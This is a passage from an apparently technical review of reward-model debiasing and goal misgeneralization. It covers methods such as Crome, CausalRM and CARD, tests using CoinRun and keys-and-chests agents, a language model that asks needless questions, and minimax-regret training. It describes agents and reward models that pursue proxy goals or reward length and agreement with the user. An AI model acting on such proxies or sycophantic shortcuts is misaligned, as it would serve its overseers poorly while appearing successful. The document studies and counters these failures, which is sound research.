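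Two established methods that choose single pairs were often statistically indistinguishable from ordinary preference learning, and in the simplest task one of them averaged 7.3 against 12.9. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for IMPEC as not particularly strong, and every method did badly in a task about finding the right door. IMPEC doesn't need anyone to name the spurious feature, but it chooses from existing recordings, so some of them must break the correlation. It may also be sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer can misplace a recording and produce many wrong labels.

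In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) aim the questions at particular features. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, then sorts a list of candidate features into three groups. An earlier statistical method finds the features the demonstrator controlled well and those they neglected, and a language model identifies those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its estimates for the first group, resets them for the neglected features and assumes weights near zero for the irrelevant ones. Most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so the usual rule for choosing informative questions selects pairs that differ in them. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on.

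In simulation, the revised starting point beat standard active learning by up to 30.8 percent when there were few questions. In a user study, the starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The method assumes that its list includes every feature that matters, and it relies on the language model to judge which ones are relevant. If the model wrongly judges a feature irrelevant, the questions are unlikely to reveal the error. When the robot gives an explanation, it interprets the person's answer as if they had ignored every feature the explanation didn't mention.

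### Asking people for their reasons

A comparison shows which option a person prefers but not why, so when two features are perfectly correlated, comparisons can't show which one the preference depends on. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, therefore recommends collecting reasons along with choices, especially where the model is most uncertain about which features to extract. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) had already tested a structured version, in which people compare two options feature by feature and describe which features matter. With a simulated person who answered correctly, this gave a more accurate reward from fewer examples than overall comparisons alone. The method requires a predefined list of features.

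Hwang and colleagues replace the list with ordinary sentences, such as "because it avoids collisions". Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the sentence into a vector $\psi$ with a fixed language model and turns the robot's behaviour into a vector $\phi$ with a trainable network. It then splits the behaviour vector into a part along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

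Training requires the part along the reason to explain the person's choice. The strict version also requires the remainder to contribute equally to both options' rewards, while a looser version only requires it to contribute less to the difference between them than the reason does. ReCouPLe's reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of other methods when correlations changed, and its policy performance on new tasks was up to twice as high.

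The person has to give the real reason, and the behaviour network has to connect it to the right feature. Attaching the words "large box" to every example doesn't guarantee that connection. If every large box in training is red, the network could compute the part along "large" from the colour and satisfy the training objective just as well. The words help most when the same reason also appears with other colours or in other tasks, because colour then no longer gives the right answer. Sharing reasons across tasks is one of the method's main features.

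### Repairs for language-model rewards

Reward models for language models have their own nuisance features, such as length, formatting and agreement with the user. There are too many to list in advance, and methods from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in where they get information about which features are nuisances.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that uses a separate language model to list the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of those qualities while changing as little else as possible. These counterfactual pairs teach the reward model what should affect the score.

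A second set of pairs teaches it what should not. Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, where both are equally useless, and labels the pair a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores and $\sigma(\Delta)=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, training adds the term

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when $\Delta=0$. The reward model therefore learns not to favour the longer or better formatted answer when neither addresses the question. This also covers side effects of the rewriting. If clearer answers came out longer, the same pair under an unrelated question teaches the model that length alone earns nothing.

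With a 9-billion-parameter model, Crome scored 87.8 percent on the RewardBench test, compared with 81.2 percent for an ordinary reward model and 82.5 percent for an earlier method that also added artificial pairs. The improvement came mostly from safety and reasoning questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. When a smaller open model did the naming and rewriting, Crome's lead over the earlier method shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points, so the quality of the model doing this work matters. Crome needs no list of spurious features, but it relies on a language model being able to name the genuine ones. Because it creates new comparisons, it can in principle break even a perfect correlation between spurious and genuine features.

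Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, adds no such information. It splits the reward model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the first part alone. A penalty limits how much information the first part can hold. A second predictor estimates the preference from the other part, and training changes the summary so that this predictor fails. The network must still be able to reconstruct the original summary from the two parts together.

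CausalRM chose the better answer in 85.6 percent of comparisons on unfamiliar mathematics datasets, against 83.0 percent for an ordinary reward model. To test for shortcuts, the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80 percent of the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and 20 percent of the rejected ones. If the additions were independent, a reward based only on the phrase, with ties broken at random, would have been right 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 71 percent for an ordinary reward model on the original data. In the test set, the phrase appeared equally often in both kinds of answer. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary model and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

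The phrase favoured the wrong answer in about 4 percent of the training pairs, so the correlation was imperfect. If it had been perfect, the method could not have separated the spurious feature from the genuine one. The second predictor removes from the second part anything that predicts preferences, including a spurious feature. Only the limit on the first part works against such a feature, and if both features predict equally well, the limit does not favour discarding the spurious one.

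CARD, the method in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025), requires someone to name the spurious feature and record it for each example. It assumes that hidden variables generate the text, and it trains an autoencoder to separate the variables that depend on the recorded feature from those that don't. The reward uses only the second group. The paper proves that this separation is possible if the recorded feature has a rich enough influence on the variables that depend on it.

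They tested CARD on data with shifting correlations and reported its worst accuracy across all the shifts. When a phrase agreeing with the user had accompanied correct answers, CARD scored 0.63 and an ordinary reward model 0.47. In shoe reviews where positive opinions had gone with mentions of colour and negative ones with mentions of size, the scores were 0.60 and 0.31. Random scoring got 0.49 in both tests, so the ordinary reward model did worse than guessing and CARD did moderately well. Part of CARD's remaining error may come from restricting the reward to information that is independent of features such as colour. If sentiment and colour go together in the training data, this restriction may also remove some of the information about sentiment that the reward needs.

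Ng and colleagues show that disagreement between labellers can help identify the genuine factors when nobody can name the spurious feature. Suppose each labeller's judgement depends on all the genuine factors and on some personal biases. Under further assumptions, including that each judgement is a weighted sum of hidden factors, the labellers' answers are enough to recover the factors they all share. This fails if every labeller has the same bias, such as a liking for long answers, because the method can't distinguish a shared bias from a genuine preference. Their experiments with text cover only the case where someone has named the spurious feature.

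## Testing whether a capable policy pursues the wrong goal

A policy trained on a correct reward can still pursue a different goal afterwards if pursuing that goal would have earned nearly the same reward in training. Inspecting the reward won't reveal this, because the reward is correct. Someone has to run the policy in situations where the two goals require different actions and work out what it is doing.

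### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues proposed in 2022 compares two kinds of explanation for a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a policy did in one run. An agent, in their sense, optimises some reward $R$. A device follows a fixed rule $d$ that picks actions from observations without optimising anything. The probability of the trajectory under each kind of explanation is an average over many candidates:

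$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward or rule is before anyone has seen the behaviour. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its runs there. We can find out which goal the policy pursues by multiplying each reward's weight by the probability of the run under that reward and comparing the results.

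Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when a system is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. A system is capable of a task if it can learn to do it well in that setting quickly compared with learning it from scratch, for example with a new prompt or a little extra training. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning.

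The two definitions can classify the same failure differently. Suppose the coin is in cell 5 of the corridor, behind a door that opens only when the robot pulls a lever, and the robot has never used a lever. When the gate opens, the robot walks to cell 21 and earns nothing. Under the first definition, this is goal misgeneralization as long as the walk looks more like the behavior of an agent than that of a device. Under the second, it depends on how quickly the robot could learn to use the lever. If that would take about as long as training a new robot, Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

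Their extra condition keeps a designer from blaming the goal when the robot couldn't have done the task anyway. But a robot can both lack the ability and have the wrong goal, and teaching it to use levers won't help if it still walks to the right. A designer can test for the wrong goal by removing the door. If the robot goes to cell 21 even when the coin lies in the open, it has the wrong goal, whether or not it can use levers.

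*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but not low reward, and that Shah and colleagues don't formally specify a reference value either. Whoever runs the test therefore has to choose a baseline for judging whether the reward is low.

### The agents-and-devices measure

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition in a 20-by-20 grid. They scripted four kinds of behaviour to match the categories they wanted to separate, rather than using trained networks, and computed both probabilities for each. Each candidate agent aimed for either one particular square or the goal, wherever it was. The devices' only input was the kind of square directly ahead. Both agents and devices could make random errors.

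| Scripted behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random steps until it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

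A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation. The walk to the goal's old location was about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation, while the random steps were about 14 times as probable under the device explanation. The measure therefore distinguishes the wrong goal from the capability failure. But it gives the robust policy in the last row the same 0.9999 as the policy with the wrong goal, so the tester still needs the reward to tell them apart.

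This confirms that the formula works on behaviour made to fit it. Whether it works on a real policy depends a lot on the weights and on the devices' inputs, as a small calculation for the corridor shows. The robot starts in cell 11, with the gate open and the coin in cell 5, and takes ten steps right. The agents have one candidate goal per cell, all equally likely, and errors are treated as in the gridworld. If the devices' only input is whether the next cell is free, one in three of them outputs "right" whenever it is. That rule accounts for the whole walk, and the probability that the robot is an agent is only about 13 percent. If the input is the cell number instead, one in 59,049 devices outputs "right" in all ten cells, and the probability for the same walk rises to 99.8 percent.

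Most shortest paths in the gridworld include turns that a device with such limited sight can get right only by luck, which makes the agent explanation more convincing. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing useful weights for the possible goals is generally hard, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They took the measure from Orseau and colleagues (2018), who had also tested it only in small gridworlds, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes. For game-playing networks, researchers have relied on less formal tests.

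### A procedure for real policies

The tester starts by listing proxy goals that a policy could have pursued in training for nearly as much reward as the intended goal. For each proxy, they build a situation where the proxy and the intended goal require different actions. They keep everything else as close to training as possible, because a large change could make the policy act incompetently.

The next step is to confirm that the policy is still competent. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and could learn the order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle. Even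 though the agent could observe the penalties it was receiving, it scored far worse than a policy that moved at random, which rarely results from incompetence.

The tester then scores the behaviour on the training reward. If the score is high, the fault lies in the reward, as the first section explained. Judging whether a score is low requires a baseline, because even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that in small mazes an agent heading for a visible object stepped on an invisible one along the way in about 20 percent of runs. They therefore counted an agent that reached one object first 80 percent of the time as having a full preference for it. They measured competence by the length of a run, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random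 one.

The last step is to test the remaining proxies against each other. In the corridor, a reinforcement learner that walks to cell 21 when the coin is in cell 5 might be heading for cell 21 or just going right. If the corridor is extended to 31 cells and the learner walks on to cell 31, it isn't heading for cell 21. If it stops at cell 21, the result is less clear, because it has never seen a higher cell number and may not have learned how to respond to one. Starting it in cell 26 would help, since a learner that is heading for cell 21 and can navigate the longer corridor should walk left.

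Sometimes the proxy is a matter of degree. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back slowly once few were left. It learned to chop so fast that it destroyed nearly all of them. To track this, the researchers ran the policy alongside a random one and one that chopped greedily, and computed

$$\text{affinity}=\frac{\text{policy's return}-\text{random return}}{\text{greedy return}-\text{random return}}.$$

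An affinity near 0 means the policy chops no more than it would by chance, and an affinity near 1 means it chops as fast as it can. The intended policy's affinity is low when trees are scarce and high when they are plentiful.

### CoinRun and the passable wall

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels, so it could handle new ones. When the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place in the test levels, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin.

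The researchers found that the agent missed the coin less often than a policy that ignores the coin would. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. The coin may therefore have had some influence on the first agent, but hardly any on the others.

An agent that runs to the right-hand end could have the goal of moving right or of reaching the wall there. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or turned back, but the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so "move right" is the better description.

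The same experiment showed that the trained system's actor and critic had learned different proxies. In actor-critic training, the actor chooses the actions and learns from the critic's estimates of how much reward is still to come. On 950 images from various stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. With the passable wall, the estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept moving the character to places where the estimate was lower.

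Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that the goal was the wall and wrongly predicted the agent's behaviour. The discrepancy also means that a perfect critic wouldn't guarantee the right behaviour, since an actor trained with it could still learn a different rule.

### Keys, chests and the colour yellow

In keys and chests, another game from the same work, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. In training, collecting keys was a means to opening chests, but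 the agent succeeded at it more often than at opening chests, which may have made it easier to learn.

This failure is milder than the one in CoinRun. The agent still opens chests, and if it eventually opens all of them, the detour only delays it. A tester who counted only opened chests could miss the wrong goal in some runs, so it helps to record the order of the agent's actions too.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent in a maze recognises its goal by colour or by shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random each time, and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time ($n=102$), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. They concluded that it generalised by colour.

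Ramanauskas and Şimşek reran the experiment and found a more complicated explanation. When the game shrank its images to the agent's input size, the line vanished about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The researchers drew new objects that stayed visible, simplified the mazes and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. But with a green line in place of the red one, many chose the line and others still chose the gem, even though the agents differed only in their random seed.

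The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and nothing in training favours one of them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that relied on green chose the green line, and those that relied on red chose the gem. With black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line predicted a good part of its choice between the gem and the red line ($R^2=0.56$), though some agents didn't fit the pattern.

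"Prefers yellow" therefore described the first test fairly but predicted the next one poorly. The result was also specific to particular agents, so a designer who retrains a policy has to test it again. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable, and a test of a few dozen agents would probably have missed it.

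### A language model that asks what 6 is

The procedure also works without reinforcement learning. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$. Every expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer always asked the user for both values before answering. The instructions were to give the value of the expression once the computer knew all the variables.

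The researchers then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. When there were one or three unknowns, the model generally asked for their values and then answered. It tended to ask an unnecessary question first when there were none. Given $6+2$, for example, it asked what 6 was, and answered 8 after the user replied "6".

Two possible proxies are "always ask two questions" and "ask at least one question before answering". The model asked only one question when an expression had one unknown, which rules out the first proxy. The second fits every case. The model could clearly do the intended task too, since it added 6 and 2 correctly one turn later, so its behaviour meets the stricter definition. It sometimes got the arithmetic wrong, but that is a separate fault and doesn't explain the extra question.

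### Which goal a policy learns when several fit

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the training data doesn't fit both goals equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. When they instead varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on the location, although those levels contained evidence against "go to the corner".

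Shah and colleagues saw something similar in a game where an agent collects apples and uses shields against monsters. Throughout training, agents earned reward for apples but not for shields. Agents trained on 25-step runs, in which monsters are almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer runs after they had destroyed the monsters. Their behavior fell somewhere between pursuing apples and pursuing only shields.

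In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for patterns in which goal agents pursue when more than one is available. Their agents learned to reach an object, such as a red cross or a blue diamond, in a small maze. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 started as copies of these and then trained on a second object. The researchers then had every agent choose between the objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair.

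They first checked whether the choices were coherent enough to describe as preferences. For each agent, they fitted a score for every object using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the rest. The agent chose the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had not required coherent preferences, because the agents in this analysis never had to choose between objects while they learned.

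Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the earlier maze result. Convolutional networks, like those used here, are also known to favour shape when they classify images. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

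Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent that first learned to reach a blue diamond and then a cross still valued blue things and diamonds. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage made the agent value that feature more, but the agent learned much less about the new feature. An agent that already goes for red things can reach a red cross without learning about crosses.

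Brown and Young describe this with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its value to a target $T$ and divides the increase among the features according to how noticeable they are. In terms of the feature values $u$, the change is

$$\Delta u=\frac{T-\phi\cdot u}{\phi^{\top}M\phi}\,M\phi,$$

where $\phi$ has a one for each feature of the training object and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $M$, fitted to the agents' choices, measures how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another.

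Suppose two agents learn according to their fitted numbers, with $T=1$ and all values starting at zero. The first trains on a red cross, which gives red a value of 0.33 and the cross shape 0.67. The second trains first on a red diamond, which gives red 0.56 and the cross shape −0.14, so a red cross already has a value of 0.42 when the agent starts training on one. This second stage adds the remaining 0.58, bringing red to 0.75 and the cross shape to 0.25. Both agents finish by training on the same object with the same reward, and both go to a red cross. If offered a blue cross and a red ring, the first should usually choose the cross and the second the ring.

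The model predicts real agents moderately well. Its average prediction error over all 298 agents in the full study, some of which trained with a second, worthless object present, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. Fitting separate feature values to each agent's own choices reduced the error to 0.125, the lowest possible for a model that adds up feature values. A version given only the last training object had an error of 0.204, so earlier stages matter too. A version given all the objects but not their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's.

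These findings help in listing suspected proxies, which should include the features a policy noticed most easily and those it learned to value earlier, but they don't replace testing the particular policy. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze. They also trained each sequence with a single random seed, and the yellow-line experiments showed how much results can depend on the seed.

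### Whether the goal is only a description

All these tests use a policy's behavior to attribute a goal to it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such attributions can't be objective, and that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system. One of their arguments is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that walks to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each added detail gives another candidate goal, and the observer has to decide where to stop.

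They also describe cases in which behaviour can't reveal a goal. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. When several agents respond to one another, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or may have a poor sense of smell. Telling which requires modelling what each mouse expects the other to do, which quickly becomes infeasible to compute. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into their framework.

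Both 2022 definitions already partly accept this, because they judge goals by behaviour. The agents-and-devices measure comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which calling something an agent means that describing it as one works well. Looking inside the network doesn't avoid the difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard note that probes of internal states face the same problem of telling a goal from a slightly more detailed one, and the CoinRun critic shows that a part that seems to represent the goal may not match what the policy does.

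For diagnosis, a description of a policy's goal is good enough if it correctly predicts what the policy will do in situations that weren't used to choose the description. At the passable wall, "move right" passed that test and "reach the wall" failed it. If the preferences that Brown and Young measured had been incoherent, no set of scores would have predicted the remaining choices. Because descriptions can fail in these ways, attributing a goal isn't merely a matter of taste. The objection is stronger at the boundary between wrong goals and missing capabilities. A policy that can't detect a faint line can look exactly like one whose goal doesn't involve lines, and the distinction then depends on how much retraining the tester counts as "quick".

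Rajcic and Søgaard mention a proposal by Everitt and colleagues that would help here. Researchers would first measure what a system can do in controlled conditions, then work out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and finally measure how close the system's behaviour comes to it. In the corridor, they would check whether the robot can see the coin and walk left before asking why it doesn't.

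### Proxies that nobody thought of

Each test separates only the goals it was designed to separate. Langosco and colleagues say that other objectives might also explain their agents' behaviour, and the maze agents that seemed to prefer yellow are one example. Shah and colleagues see a deeper problem with features that never change in training. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned, before the pandemic, to book a restaurant table whenever its user wanted to see a friend. Nobody would have thought to test what it did when people preferred to meet by video.

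A systematic search for possible wrong goals can depend less on the tester's imagination. The tester can list everything that stayed fixed in training and vary one thing at a time, whether or not it seems relevant. Shah and colleagues suggested measuring what fraction of these features lead to a wrong goal when they change. Brown and Young came close to this by testing every pair of objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on, which was feasible because their objects had only two properties. Varying one thing at a time also misses wrong goals that lead to different behaviour from the intended goal only when two things change together, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

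In some cases the tester can read the policy instead. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies in the form of decision trees, which choose actions by applying simple conditions to the inputs. In its case study, an agent had to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner while avoiding lava that never moved. The paper argues that a person can detect the wrong goal by looking at the tree, without designing special test levels. It then checked for misgeneralization on levels with a randomly placed goal and lava in other places. Reading a tree this way requires inputs that mean something to the reader, such as the kind of square at a given position. A tree of conditions on thousands of pixels would be much harder to interpret, and most policies that people want to check are neural networks rather than trees.

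## Training so that the policy learns the intended goal

The most direct remedy for a policy that pursues the wrong goal is to vary whatever stayed fixed in training. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun by training new agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomising its position in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin, and larger shares reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues spread coins evenly over only the rightmost 20 percent of each training level, the agent still learned to collect coins anywhere.

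The maze agents that headed for the upper right corner needed more varied training mazes. When Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could be, the agents did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because a mouse that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese when the region is small, so it loses little reward. A proxy goal can therefore survive training because following it either rarely reduces the reward or reduces it only slightly each time.

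### The corridor with a few unusual levels

Suppose a share $p$ of the corridor's training levels has the coin at cell 1 instead of cell 21. The robot earns one point for reaching the coin, and the run ends ten steps after the gate opens, so the robot has time to reach only one end. A robot that always goes right earns an average of $1-p$, compared with 1 for a robot that goes to the coin. At $p=0.02$, the robot that always goes right averages 0.98. If training stops once the robot earns 98 percent of the possible reward, the robot may have learned either behavior.

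The difference is much clearer when we look at each level separately. A policy's regret in a level is the highest return any policy could earn there minus the return this policy earns. The robot that always goes right has a regret of 0 when the coin is at cell 21 and 1 when the coin is at cell 1, however rare those levels are.

### Minimising the worst regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* turns this observation into a training objective. Let $V(\pi,\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal. The regret is then

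$$G(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta).$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, with margin $C$, if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return under the intended goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. The dangerous case has $\alpha$ close to 0 and $\beta$ close to 1. Since real training is imperfect, the analysis assumes that training may return any policy within $\epsilon$ of the best score on its objective.

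The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under the theorem, if $\alpha\le\epsilon$, training may return a policy that pursues the proxy in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\epsilon$. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels.

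The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, the objective of making the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\max_\theta G(\pi,\theta).$$

If the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so this minimum is zero. A policy within $\epsilon$ of the minimum therefore loses at most $\epsilon$ in any level, and at most $\epsilon$ on average over any mix of levels it meets in deployment. In the corridor with $\epsilon=0.02$, this rules out the robot that always goes right. A robot that meets the bound must reach the coin at cell 1 in at least 98 percent of runs, even if only one training level in a million puts the coin there. Conversely, a policy that stays within $\epsilon$ of the best return under every possible mix of levels is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum.

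The guarantee weakens when the policy can't see everything that matters. Suppose the robot can't see the coin, which may be at either end. Its best strategy against the worst case is to choose a direction at random, with equal probability, which gives a regret of 0.5 in every level. If the coin is at cell 21 throughout deployment, the robot earns half a point per level on average, while always going right would have earned the full point.

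Maximising the worst return works poorly as an alternative to minimising the worst regret, because the levels with the worst returns are the impossible ones, such as a maze in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy earns zero in these levels, so the mouse learns nothing from them. Their regret is also zero, so a search for high regret passes over them. When the researchers tried training on the levels with the lowest returns, about 80 percent of the selected levels were impossible for most training mixes, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary levels. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary levels.

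Regret has its own limitation, because it measures distance from the best outcome rather than harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes this criticism of theoretical results stated relative to the optimum, and proposes comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Suppose this baseline is worth 0. If the best policy earns 10 and ours earns 5, our policy is useful. If the best policy earns 0 and ours earns −5, we would be better off without it. The regret is 5 in both cases, so training on regret gives them the same priority.

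### How the search for bad levels works

In practice, an algorithm called the adversary must search for levels where the current policy has high regret. The researchers tested two existing adversaries, each of which keeps a store of 4,096 levels. The simpler one, prioritized level replay (PLR), randomly chooses at each step either to draw new levels from the ordinary training mix and estimate the policy's regret in them, or to train the policy on stored levels and update their estimates. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates in the store.

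In the corridor, the robot that always goes right has regret only in the levels with the coin at cell 1, so those levels accumulate in the store. Once they make up half of the levels used for training, going right earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.98. When the robot learns to go to the coin, its regret in those levels falls, so they lose their priority.

The second adversary, ACCEL, also makes random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting position, and keeps an altered level if the policy's regret in it is high. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level the adversary had already found.

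Both adversaries need to know the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. The practical estimate of regret subtracts the current policy's average return from the highest return achieved in that level during training. This estimate can miss the levels where the policy does worst. If the corridor robot has never reached the coin at cell 1, its highest and average returns there are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0. Even if the robot randomly steps left one time in ten, the chance of ten left steps in a row is one in ten billion. The researchers therefore also tested an exact estimate, using a separate program to solve each maze.

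### What regret-based training achieved

The experiments used three small maze games adapted from those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to go to the dish. In the third, keys and chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001 to 10 percent.

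For ordinary training to teach the intended goal, distinguishing levels had to make up about 10 percent of the training levels in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1 percent in the dish game. So the 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun isn't a general rule. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 percent, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact estimate did well in all three games at every share above zero. This is impressive because ordinary training at a share of 0.001 percent would include only about 16 distinguishing levels in 200 million steps, at 128 steps per level.

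The practical estimate did less well, and in keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels, so the policy rarely earns a high return there by chance, and the adversary underestimates the policy's regret. Below some share of distinguishing levels, most of the methods failed in the other games too. Even with a method that usually succeeded, the mouse could still handle particular cheese positions badly.

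If the training mix contains no distinguishing levels, PLR has none to select. ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. Somebody has to give the editor control over the feature that matters, but they don't need to know that it matters.

Regret-based runs in the two cheese games took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for ordinary training, because the adversary needs extra trial runs. Ordinary training was still less effective when given the extra time. In the dish game, longer ordinary training gradually fixed the problem at a share of 0.1 percent, but at lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps were less effective than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

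Results in the dish game also depended heavily on the observations. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's only once. When they encoded each once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Making the proxy less prominent may therefore be an easy remedy when a designer controls the inputs and knows what the proxy is.

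Including distinguishing levels from the start is probably also better than adding them at the end. Brown and Young's agents kept some of their early preferences, and reversing the order of two training goals that shared a feature could significantly change the agents' final preferences. This evidence is only indirect, because Brown and Young varied the goal object, not the share of distinguishing levels.

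### Choosing between several rewards

Sometimes a designer can observe levels that distinguish the candidate goals but has no rewards for them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *CoinRun* using an algorithm called ACE. Their agent first trained with rewards on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without rewards, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

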